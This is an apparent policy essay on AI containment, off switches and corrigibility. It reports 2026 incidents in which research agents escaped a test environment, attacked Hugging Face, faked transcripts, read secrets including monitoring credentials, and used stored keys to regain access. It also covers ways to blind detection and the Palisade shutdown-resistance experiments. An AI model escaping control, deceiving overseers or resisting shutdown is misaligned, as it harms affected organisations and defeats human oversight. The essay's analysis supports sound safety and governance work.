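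OpenAI answers that some research needs internet access because agents in certain tests have to browse the web or install software, and that it had tried to balance security against usefulness. A strict rule would make some of this work slower and some tests less realistic. Developers could copy the software they need onto isolated machines, but they can't copy the whole internet. The rule would therefore hinder research, though much less than a ban on the subject would.

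Containment may also get harder. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. Developers would also have to train agents to be less inclined to break out, and nobody knows how to write a rule that requires this.

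Rules for biology research have sometimes gone beyond containment. In 2014, the US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, because officials had decided that the choice of subject was itself a problem. The pause lasted until 2017. Supporters of containment rules for AI will probably be asked whether some AI research should also be restricted because of its subject.

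Containment rules could also cover what happens after an escape. METR wants independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They could investigate further by removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. These investigations would require a lot of access to a company's secrets, but they would interfere with research only after something had gone wrong, which ought to appeal to people who share Etzioni's preference for acting on actual harm.

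Congress has paid little attention to test environments. According to Common Dreams, the Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary guidelines on deploying agents safely. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves out structured tests. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers could examine containment as part of their general review, but only at the largest developers.

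### Checks before training or release

A stricter approach would require developers to get approval before they go ahead. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists duties that a government could impose on frontier developers, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, estimating how likely and how serious the main risks are, and adopting security measures.

A Senate bill, S. 2938, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Programme staff would attack the models as a determined outsider might, report the risks to the developer and, where feasible, bring in independent assessors. According to CongressDocket, the penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day. The programme would also write containment protocols, but the bill calls them "recommended", according to Congress.wiki.

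Tests of this kind need an existing model. A check before training is harder because the official has only a plan to examine. If capabilities do arrive unexpectedly, neither the developer nor the official can say with confidence what the finished model will be able to do. This unpredictability is an argument for acting early, but it also undermines checks before training. An official who had to predict whether a model would become dangerous would mostly be guessing, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that the state was restricting people because of a guess.

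The official could sensibly inspect the laboratory instead. Before a large training run, the official can check whether someone could steal the weights, whether agents in training can reach the internet, and who has the authority to stop the run. The official can also ask the developer to pause at agreed points and test the partly trained model. These checks would have been relevant to the incidents of May and September, and they don't require anyone to forecast what a model will learn. They would still amount to a licence for research if the official could refuse permission, so Etzioni would presumably oppose them. But judging security and procedures is a much narrower power than deciding which ideas are safe to pursue.

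### A halt and the Sanders–Casar bills

The most drastic remedy is to stop development. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives the bill numbers as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

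The bills would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. They would also temporarily pause advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Landes puts the threshold for the pause at 10^25 operations, the same as the European Union's, so the pause would probably cover many models already in use if it applied to them.

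After the pause, developers would have to send the department a plan before starting development and get its approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bills would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, according to the sponsors' announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A company that broke the law could face forced dissolution (the "corporate death penalty"), and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

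Some people in the industry support the plan. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The sponsors also pointed to the summer's incidents. Sanders's office complained that companies had promised to pause if their technology became unsafe and had taken no meaningful steps to do so. This was too harsh on OpenAI, which had stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July and held back its largest planned training run in August.

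Superintelligence is difficult to define. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later announcement refers to an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". A system that equals people at most office work and surpasses them at none would fall under the first definition but not the second. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity, and nobody has a reliable test for that. Engineers would need to know in advance whether the ban covered their work, because violating it would carry a 20-year sentence.

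The precursor characteristics raise the opposite problem, because some of them may be too common. Agents in OpenAI's tests faked parts of their own transcripts, which looks very much like a capacity to deceive. If that phrase were applied literally, the law might ban a large share of existing models. Casar probably does not want this, since he says that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs.

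Critics in the technology industry told Casar that the United States shouldn't impose a pause on itself without an international agreement. The bills would direct the government to seek an agreement and to use export controls in the meantime. But the domestic pause wouldn't depend on reaching one, so Etzioni's earlier worry about China applies fully.

The length of the pause is also hard to predict. It would end when the new department had its rules in place, so a Congress slow to fund the department or a president slow to staff it would prolong the halt. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, have a time limit. The pause could also hurt safety research, because researchers need to work with models that have a dangerous capability to learn how to remove it. The sponsors' summaries don't make clear how much of that work could continue.

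Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit" but that he wanted a more measured approach. The incidents of 2026 support his caution, since each began with a failure to contain or supervise agents, and a narrower law could address such failures. The case for a halt depends on the further belief that future systems will defeat any containment people can build. Cohen and his co-authors gave a serious argument for that belief, but the summer's events don't establish it, because OpenAI's test environment had faults that its staff knew about, or could have found, before the attack.

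The politics may shift in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that a new group, Irreplaceable, has begun a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development. In a September poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but that does not mean they would support prison terms for researchers. The leading proposals in Congress are milder and include safety standards, independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports. The Sanders–Casar bills were still in committee in November and, like the FRONTIER Act, will probably lapse in early January. A new version would need the signature of President Trump, who has opposed limits on the industry.

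## What an off switch is and what makes it work

Etzioni wanted every AI system to have an off switch but never specified what it should turn off. This is obvious for a chess program on a laptop. But a commercial model may run on thousands of chips in several countries while its developer trains the next version, so someone has to decide which part of this to halt.

Broadly, an off switch is any means for humans to halt a running AI system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes a system that lets an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing to an ongoing harm. Requiring only belief is realistic, because someone usually has to act before the cause is certain.

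### What people can stop

The smallest thing an off switch can stop is a single action, such as a payment that an agent is about to send. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an off switch called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. A developer can go further and halt all of a model's inference or stop a training run. A data centre's owner can cut the power to everything inside it.

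Stopping one of these often leaves the others running. If a developer stops a model's inference for customers, it can still train the model's successor. Stopping that training run doesn't shut down the version already on sale.

People also use the term for measures milder or more drastic than a halt. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI during inference, lists limiting the rate of requests, suspending a customer, rolling back to an earlier version of a model, retiring a version and terminating the whole platform.

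Throttling limits how fast a system can act without stopping it. An agent that can make only one request a minute may still delete a file, but people have more time to notice. Suspending one customer doesn't interrupt service for the others, provided the company can tell its customers apart. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to the law professor Perez in *The Law of Stop* (2026).

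Rolling back to an earlier version keeps a service running, but it helps only if that version lacks the fault. Retiring a version after a notice period is too slow for an emergency.

Deleting the weights is irreversible if no other copy exists, but it doesn't necessarily halt a copy that is already running, because the chips work from weights in their own memory. It also destroys evidence that investigators may need. OpenAI stopped short of deletion after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It reports that it put the research model's weights in restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

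### Where a halt can happen and who controls it

Feldgoise and colleagues sort off switches by level, from the chips and power supply up to the software that lets an agent act. Each level has an "intervention owner", an organisation that has technical control over the switch and may not be the system's developer. The table shows who typically controls each level and how much a halt at that level can stop.

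| Level | Who controls it | Narrow halt | Broad halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The company running the agent | One action or one agent | All the company's agents |
| Credentials | Whoever issued them | One agent's access to one service | Access for everyone who shares the credentials |
| Model access | The developer or a cloud company | One customer | Every product that relies on the model |
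| Inference | Whoever runs the model | One job | All the model's output |
| Network | A network operator | Traffic from one internet address | Connections among many addresses |
| Chips and power | The data centre's owner | One chip | Every customer's work in the building |

During the July attack, OpenAI could have halted the agents' inference, but Hugging Face could only shut them out of its own systems. Shutting them out protected nobody else, and on 19 July agents were breaking into more of OpenAI's infrastructure.

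A narrow halt does less collateral damage but requires more information. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that before ordering a shutdown, officials may need to find out where the incident comes from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who is responsible for that intervention and how to check that it worked. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer may only need to block an account. If an agent has escaped without its developer's knowledge, organisations may have to coordinate several broad halts. Helen Toner, who directs CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said there is "not gonna be a single kill switch that can fix all our problems", according to NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*.

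Cutting the mains supply to a data centre might not be enough to halt a model, because data centres have backup systems to preserve their work during a power cut (The Indian Express, 2026). Some engineers therefore want controls in the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with valid authorisation, so that withholding it would stop them. It said that existing versions of this technology would need hardening against attack and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. In TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said that software safety work assumes people can switch off the hardware, and that he wanted to make sure they could.

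*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also considers limits on interconnects, the links that let many chips work together. Such limits could be less disruptive than cutting the power, because a data centre might still run small jobs while large training runs became impractical.

### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, an off switch for its research models that works at the inference level. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains how it works. When a researcher starts a job, such as a test or a training experiment, the job registers with Control Room and receives an ID linked to an approved safety case, which sets out why the work is safe enough to run. The job attaches this ID to every request for model output. The inference engine, which runs the model, checks that the job still has permission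 before answering each request. Once a person or a monitoring system signals Control Room to stop the job, the engine rejects the job's requests.

The researcher's code keeps running but gets no more output from the model. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI didn't want to put the switch in that code because research code is decentralised and changes often, whereas inference passes through fewer, more uniform programs. The switch can also halt reinforcement learning, which depends on the model's output. The switch takes up to 35 seconds to work because the system caches (temporarily stores) permissions to cope with the volume of requests.

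This seems a sensible design, but it doesn't undo what an agent has already done. A program that the agent started on another machine will keep running. In July, OpenAI's responders had to shut down six sets of software containers that agents had created and disable 311 repositories that agents were using to exchange messages. Halting an agent also doesn't remove what it has left in storage. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found code and key material that earlier agents had stored, and used them to regain administrator access.

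Control Room also works only on jobs that require its permission. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside the system. OpenAI has not published independent test results or said how often false alarms have stopped legitimate work, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

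### Lessons from factory machinery

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the international standard for emergency stops on machinery. It requires that a single human action trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override the machine's other operations. It must stay in force until someone resets it by hand, and resetting it must not restart the machine.

Under the standard, nobody should have to think about the consequences before pressing the button. This is reasonable in a factory because the designer has to ensure beforehand that stopping the machine creates no additional hazards. Nobody has worked out in advance everything that depends on a general-purpose model, so officials answering CSET's questions have to weigh the consequences themselves.

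Under the standard, an emergency stop can supplement guards and other protection but can't replace them. The standard exempts machines on which an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk. Etzioni's off-switch requirement for "any AI" has no such exemption.

A separate standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for users of its robot arms. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a halt in a controlled way and then removes power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on. *Stop Category*, by the industrial sensor maker wenglor, says that only categories 0 and 1 are suitable for emergencies.

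Cutting the power at once is not always the safest way to stop a machine, because a heavy wheel keeps turning after its motor loses power. Schneider Electric warns its customers to keep people away while a machine coasts to a stop. A controlled stop can use the motor to slow the wheel. Perez explains that stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause the leak that the operators wanted to prevent, so trained staff shut the plant down in a set order. In each case, the aim is to reach a safe state, which may take power and time. Many of the robotaxis that stalled during San Francisco's power cut had stopped without reaching a safe state.

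An AI agent can cause the same problem. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to move patient records to a new database. The agent copies a batch, deletes the originals and then updates the index that other programs use to find records. If someone halts the agent between the deletion and the update, the records still exist, but a doctor who searches for them finds nothing.

Databases guard against this by grouping changes into transactions. If the agent stops halfway through a transaction, the database undoes the changes already made in it. But an ordinary transaction covers only one database, and the agent may also be sending emails and making payments. The equivalent of a category 1 stop would finish or reverse the current step, record how far the agent had got, and then cut it off.

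Those extra seconds could also help an agent that is doing harm. An operator therefore needs a controlled stop for ordinary faults and an immediate one for an agent that is attacking something. The harness or the database should do the cleanup, since relying on an agent that the operator has just decided to stop would be unwise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends a wider plan that settles who can authorise a shutdown, how other components will respond and which functions must continue by independent means.

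### Stopping in time

If humans are always to retain the ability to stop an AI system, someone has to notice the danger and someone with authority has to order a halt. The command then has to reach every copy of the system, and every copy has to obey it. All this must happen before the harm does:

**detection time + decision time + execution time < time to harm**

The clock starts when the dangerous activity begins. Execution time runs from the order until the last relevant copy halts.

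In the Hugging Face case, agents got back onto the internet on 8 July and broke into the company's systems on 11 July, so the time to harm was about three days. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came on 19 July, 11 days after they got back online. Staff stopped the evaluation by the next day, so decision and execution together took about a day. Detection, decision and execution, the left side of the inequality, therefore took about 12 days, compared with about three days to harm on the right side.

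Even with a switch that acted in one second, OpenAI would still have needed at least 11 days to shut down the agents, because it first had to identify them. By the time it did, the attack had been over for a week.

Early detection isn't enough. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, but the on-call staff let the evaluation continue.

Authority and a working switch aren't enough either if nobody uses them. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026, got caught in the steps, and died ten days later. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button, but riders walked past for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped the escalator.

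OpenAI's responders must now pause the activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios. Including Control Room's 35 seconds, the activity should stop little more than half an hour after an alert. In July, agents gained administrator control over several Hugging Face clusters, or groups of servers, in under 13 hours, according to the software developer Willison in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. To stop an attack at that speed, OpenAI would have to detect it within roughly 12 hours.

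OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That would be early enough, but the company made this estimate already knowing what the attack looked like. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only eight every time. A faster switch doesn't help if nobody detects the attack. Better detection also costs money. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's system adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

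Execution time grows with the number of machines. In an example from the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026), a stop command passes from a control panel to a central store, then to regional copies of that store, then to the servers, with delays that add up to three minutes. OpenAI took far longer to find everything it needed to stop. It halted the evaluation on 20 July but didn't shut down the last known version from the research model's family until 29 July.

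Many businesses that use agents are less prepared. Kiteworks, a security software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 per cent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Kiteworks has an interest in finding such gaps, but Perez also found that nothing had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. When a stop had been possible, physical and agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means to stop them, while cases such as deepfakes and fraud mostly lacked anyone with clear authority to do so. Two language models classified the incidents, so these figures are best treated as rough.

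Operators can also lengthen the time between an agent's action and the harm it causes. A bank could hold an agent's large payments for an hour, and a hospital could keep deleted records for a month. Such delays may help more than making the off switch a few seconds faster. But some harms are immediate. Switching off an agent can't bring back a confidential file it has already emailed to a stranger, so the operator has to prevent the email from being sent.

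### What "impregnable" could mean

An impregnable off switch is literally one that nobody can defeat, which no engineer can guarantee. "Impregnable" could mean that the switch always works, that outsiders can't disable it, or that they can't press it without permission. It could also mean that the AI system can't interfere with the switch, which depends partly on whether the system would try.

If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, OpenAI's system blocks all requests to the models it covers. The Insider reports that this already applied to frontier research in November and that OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest. An attacker therefore can't free an agent by disabling the switch, but could halt the company's research that way. This is probably a good trade-off for a laboratory, but a hospital that relies on a model in its emergency department might prefer the model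 to keep running if the switch failed.

A factory's emergency stop is fairly safe from strangers because they would have to get into the building to press it. ISO 13850 also describes a protective shroud that makes accidental presses less likely. An AI company's switch has to work over a network, so a hacker might reach it from anywhere. The title of the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) overstates this danger. Wrongly halting a model that writes advertisements would be a nuisance, but it would be much more serious to halt one that power companies or air traffic controllers couldn't do without.

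An attacker can also defeat an off switch by interfering with the detection that should trigger it. In July, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's systems, and Axios reports that these included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Anyone who used such credentials to stop the sensors from reporting might prevent the switch from ever being triggered. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic had fixed only some of them by September.

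A more realistic standard would resemble the one for safes, which testing laboratories rate by how many minutes they withstand an attack with tools. A developer could show that its switch withstands a specified attacker for long enough to halt the system, and that an independent second method works if the first fails. To prevent abuse, the developer could require two people to approve a broad halt, but this would slow the decision. It might therefore let any engineer on duty stop a single job but require a second approval to halt a model that hospitals depend on.

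## Whether an AI system would let itself be switched off

How robust an off switch needs to be depends partly on whether the AI system it controls would interfere with it. Theorists debated this question long before any machine could have tried to interfere, and researchers have been testing it on commercial models since 2025.

### Why a system might resist shutdown

In the best-known argument, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) claimed that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown unless its designers took special precautions. The robot picks whichever action leads to the most chess, and it plays no chess while it is off, so actions that keep it running score higher than actions that let somebody switch it off. This reasoning doesn't assume a survival instinct. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) remarked that his nine-year-old nephew easily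 understood this logic, although very smart people kept arguing against it.

Staying on helps with almost any goal, so philosophers call it an instrumentally convergent goal. A system's "reason" to stay on is just that it would score higher on its goal, and it needn't feel anything about shutdown. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, was pessimistic about simple safeguards and predicted that a truly intelligent system would treat any barrier to modifying itself as a problem to solve. Presumably it would treat a barrier around its off switch the same way.

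The argument applies only to a system that can recognise a threat to its goal and act on it. AlphaGo, Etzioni's example of intelligence without autonomy, could do neither. The argument has become more relevant as developers have given systems more autonomy, because an agent that can run commands on a company's servers may have both abilities.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) says he thinks the argument leaves out too much, because a system may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on against their orders would help with some of its goals and harm others, so nobody can predict its behaviour without knowing how it weighs them. He is mainly concerned with existential catastrophe, which would frustrate most goals that anyone is likely to give a machine. That is a fair reply to people who expect extinction, but an off switch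 also has to work in smaller emergencies, where an agent could be damaging a customer's database and still making good progress on all its goals.

### What a corrigible system would do

Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by its human overseers. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible system more fully as one that tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the system tends to repair it, or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes, and ensures that any new agents it builds are corrigible too.

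The definition requires much more than obeying an order to stop. An agent that stops on command but has already started an uncontrolled copy of itself meets only part of it.

To make the problem manageable, Soares and his co-authors considered an agent with a single shutdown button. They wanted to give it goals that would meet five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
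2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands as well.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal job as well as it can.

The third requirement is needed because an agent that gets a high score for shutting down might do something alarming to make its programmers press the button.

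A numerical example shows why the second and third requirements are in tension. Suppose finishing a job is worth 10 points to the agent, with a 50 per cent chance that somebody will press the shutdown button first. By giving up 1 point of the job's value, the agent can either cut that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90. If shutdown is worth nothing, leaving the button alone yields 5 points on average and lowering the chance yields 8.1, so the agent lowers it. If shutdown is worth 20 points, leaving the button alone yields 15 and raising the chance yields 18.9, so the agent raises it. If shutdown is worth 10 points, the agent does best by leaving the button alone.

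The designer has to match the reward for shutdown to whatever the agent could earn by carrying on, and that amount changes with the situation. Even a perfect match only makes the agent indifferent to its shutdown button, so it has no reason to break the button but also no reason to repair it. Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all five requirements.

They also rejected penalising an agent for deception or for blocking the button. An agent that would still gain by misleading its programmers has a reason to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread instead of redesigning the toaster.

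### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), from the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a machine unsure of what people want has another reason to leave its off switch alone, because it can learn something from a person's decision to switch it off.

In the game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The robot aims to benefit the human but doesn't know U. It can act at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by announcing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

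A rational human who knows U allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. Deferring therefore yields the larger of U and 0 in every case. A robot that decides alone has to make one choice for all cases, so the best it can get is the larger of U's average and 0. In symbols, with E for the average over the robot's beliefs:

**E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)**

In every case, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average can't be smaller than the average of either. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

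Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to U being +10 and 0.4 to U being −10. The table shows the average result of each choice, where e is the probability that the human makes the wrong decision.

| Robot's choice | If U = +10 | If U = −10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a rational human | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −10e | 6 − 10e |

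Deferring to a rational human gives the robot an average payoff of 6, compared with 2 for acting on its own, because the human blocks the harmful case. If the human errs 10% of the time, deferring still yields 5 on average. If the human errs more than 40% of the time, deferring yields less than 2, and the robot does better by bypassing the human.

More generally, if p is the robot's confidence that the action is good, deferring yields 10(p − e) and acting yields 10(2p − 1). Acting is better when p is greater than 1 − e, that is, when the robot is more confident in its action than in the human's judgement. If the human decides by tossing a coin, the robot does better by acting without deferring whenever it expects the action to do more good than harm.

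A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring. If it is sure that U is +10, acting and deferring to a rational human both yield 10. If the human might err, deferring yields less on average, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch. If it is sure that U is −10, it can switch itself off. The argument therefore works only for a machine that is unsure what people want and reasonably confident in their judgement.

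Sometimes a robot should override a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has good information about what it is supposed to do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. But a frontier model that assesses its operator's judgement as poor would follow the same reasoning, even if that assessment is wrong.

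The original paper used simple assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't choose a useful action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors found that uncertainty reduces a robot's value more sharply when it has more options. That is discouraging for general-purpose agents, which have a great many options.

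### Mistaken machines and uninformed humans

The game also assumes that the robot hasn't ruled out the truth about what the person wants. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that programming errors can remove a robot's incentive to follow shutdown commands. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the theory behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's goals by observing what that person does.

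If the programmers forget to tell the robot that its action could be harmful, it will be certain that U is +10 and treat any attempt to switch it off as a human mistake. This is a serious weakness, because people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the programmers got something wrong.

Whether a robot defers can also depend on what it and the human each know. *The Off-Switch Game* notes that a human may know something the robot doesn't, which is a reason to defer, but the reverse can also happen. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines the case in which the players don't see everything. Suppose the robot has read test results that the human hasn't seen and is 90 per cent confident that its action is good. If the human errs one time in five, the formula above gives 8 for acting and 7 for deferring. The robot would bypass a fairly reliable human even though its only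 goal was to help.

The AI system could show the human the test results first, which might make deferring the better choice again. But an agent that processes thousands of files an hour will often have information that its operator has no time to read.

Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked, raise a problem they call fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is still unsure what that colour is, but its uncertainty isn't about whether people want the paperclips. Soares and his co-authors had made a similar point about a system told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried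 to stop it from drugging people.

The Berkeley group acknowledged a related limit of its game, in which the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision about the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself.

These objections show that a designer would have to get a lot right before relying on the theorem, though they don't refute it. Developers also don't build today's language models around explicit probabilities for what people want, so the game can't predict whether a particular model will stop when told to.

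### Thornley's theorem and his remedy

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, reduced the shutdown problem to three requirements. An agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, it shouldn't try to make anyone press it or stop them from doing so, and it should otherwise pursue its goals competently.

According to Thorstad, Thornley proved that these demands conflict for agents that meet six conditions. Most of the conditions concern consistency, such as that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The most disputed condition is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. If an agent that meets all six conditions prefers something it expects from staying on to something it expects from shutdown, it will reliably prevent the button from being pressed.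 If it has the opposite preference, it will cause the button to be pressed.

Thorstad replies that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told. Likewise, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and an agent that respects people's wishes will also care about the request itself.

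The point about danger repeats the off-switch game's argument, so it has the weakness that Carey found, which is that an agent that is wrong about what people want may ignore the warning. The point about respect holds only if training has already produced an agent that cares about obeying. That could well be true of a particular model, but its developer would need to test it.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argue that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in situations its training didn't cover. They assume that it is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its behaviour in training, and show that in some new situations most such goals would give it a reason to stay on. Thorstad objects that models carry lessons over from one situation to another, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. He is right that training shapes behaviour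 in new situations, though experiments on shutdown suggest that it does so unevenly.

Under Thornley's proposal, POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories), the agent can prefer one way of spending an hour to another, but it has no preference between running for one hour and running for two. It therefore has no reason to prolong its run.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, have trained small agents to behave roughly like this. The agents move around a grid and collect coins, and a button on the grid delays the end of the game. An ordinary agent learns to press it whenever the extra time would let it collect more coins. The POST-trained agents choose more or less at random between the short game and the long one, then collect nearly as many coins as they can in the time they have.

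These agents miss coins they could have collected. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit, because a designer can put any number of coins out of reach in the short game. Some of this loss is acceptable, since an agent that extends its own run to collect more coins is doing what an off switch is meant to prevent. But an agent that looks after a server for months might need to keep itself running, and choosing at random whether to do so would make it useless. Success on a small grid is also weak evidence that the method would work for a language model with thousands of possible actions.

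### Palisade's experiment and Google DeepMind's reply

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and his colleagues there gave leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Some interfered with the shutdown and carried on. Thorstad reports that in a later version with 13 models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

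Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the researchers told the models in the user's message to allow the shutdown, GPT-5's resistance rate fell to 0 and o3's to 2 per cent, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent of runs. Grok 4's rate was 67 per cent when they added that this applied even if the task was unfinished, and it dropped to 2 per cent only when they said that the instruction took priority over all others.

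Perez notes that moving the shutdown instruction to the system prompt made most models more likely to resist. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions where developers put their most important rules, and it normally takes priority over the user's messages. He concludes that even a firm instruction is only one of the factors that affect what a model does.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, argued in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025) that the models were confused about their instructions. They built a similar test and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times for each version of the instructions. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately requested the next problem, so trying to hand in its answers first counted as a failure.

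With the original instructions, Gemini complied in 7 per cent of runs. The rate rose to 84 per cent when the researchers warned Gemini that a shutdown might come and told it to comply, and to 100 per cent when they said that shutdown took precedence over everything else and explained how to comply. Gemini still complied in every run when they said they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs with the clearer instructions.

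Gemini's written reasoning supported this explanation. In a third of the failures under the original instructions, it included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. When the researchers scheduled the shutdown for after the maths task, so that the two no longer conflicted, all three models complied every time.

BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a one-week project that repeated Palisade's test on o4-mini, with 100 runs for each set of instructions, and found the same pattern. The model resisted in about 15 per cent of runs, compared with 23.4 per cent in Palisade's test, and in none after the researcher adopted Google DeepMind's wording.

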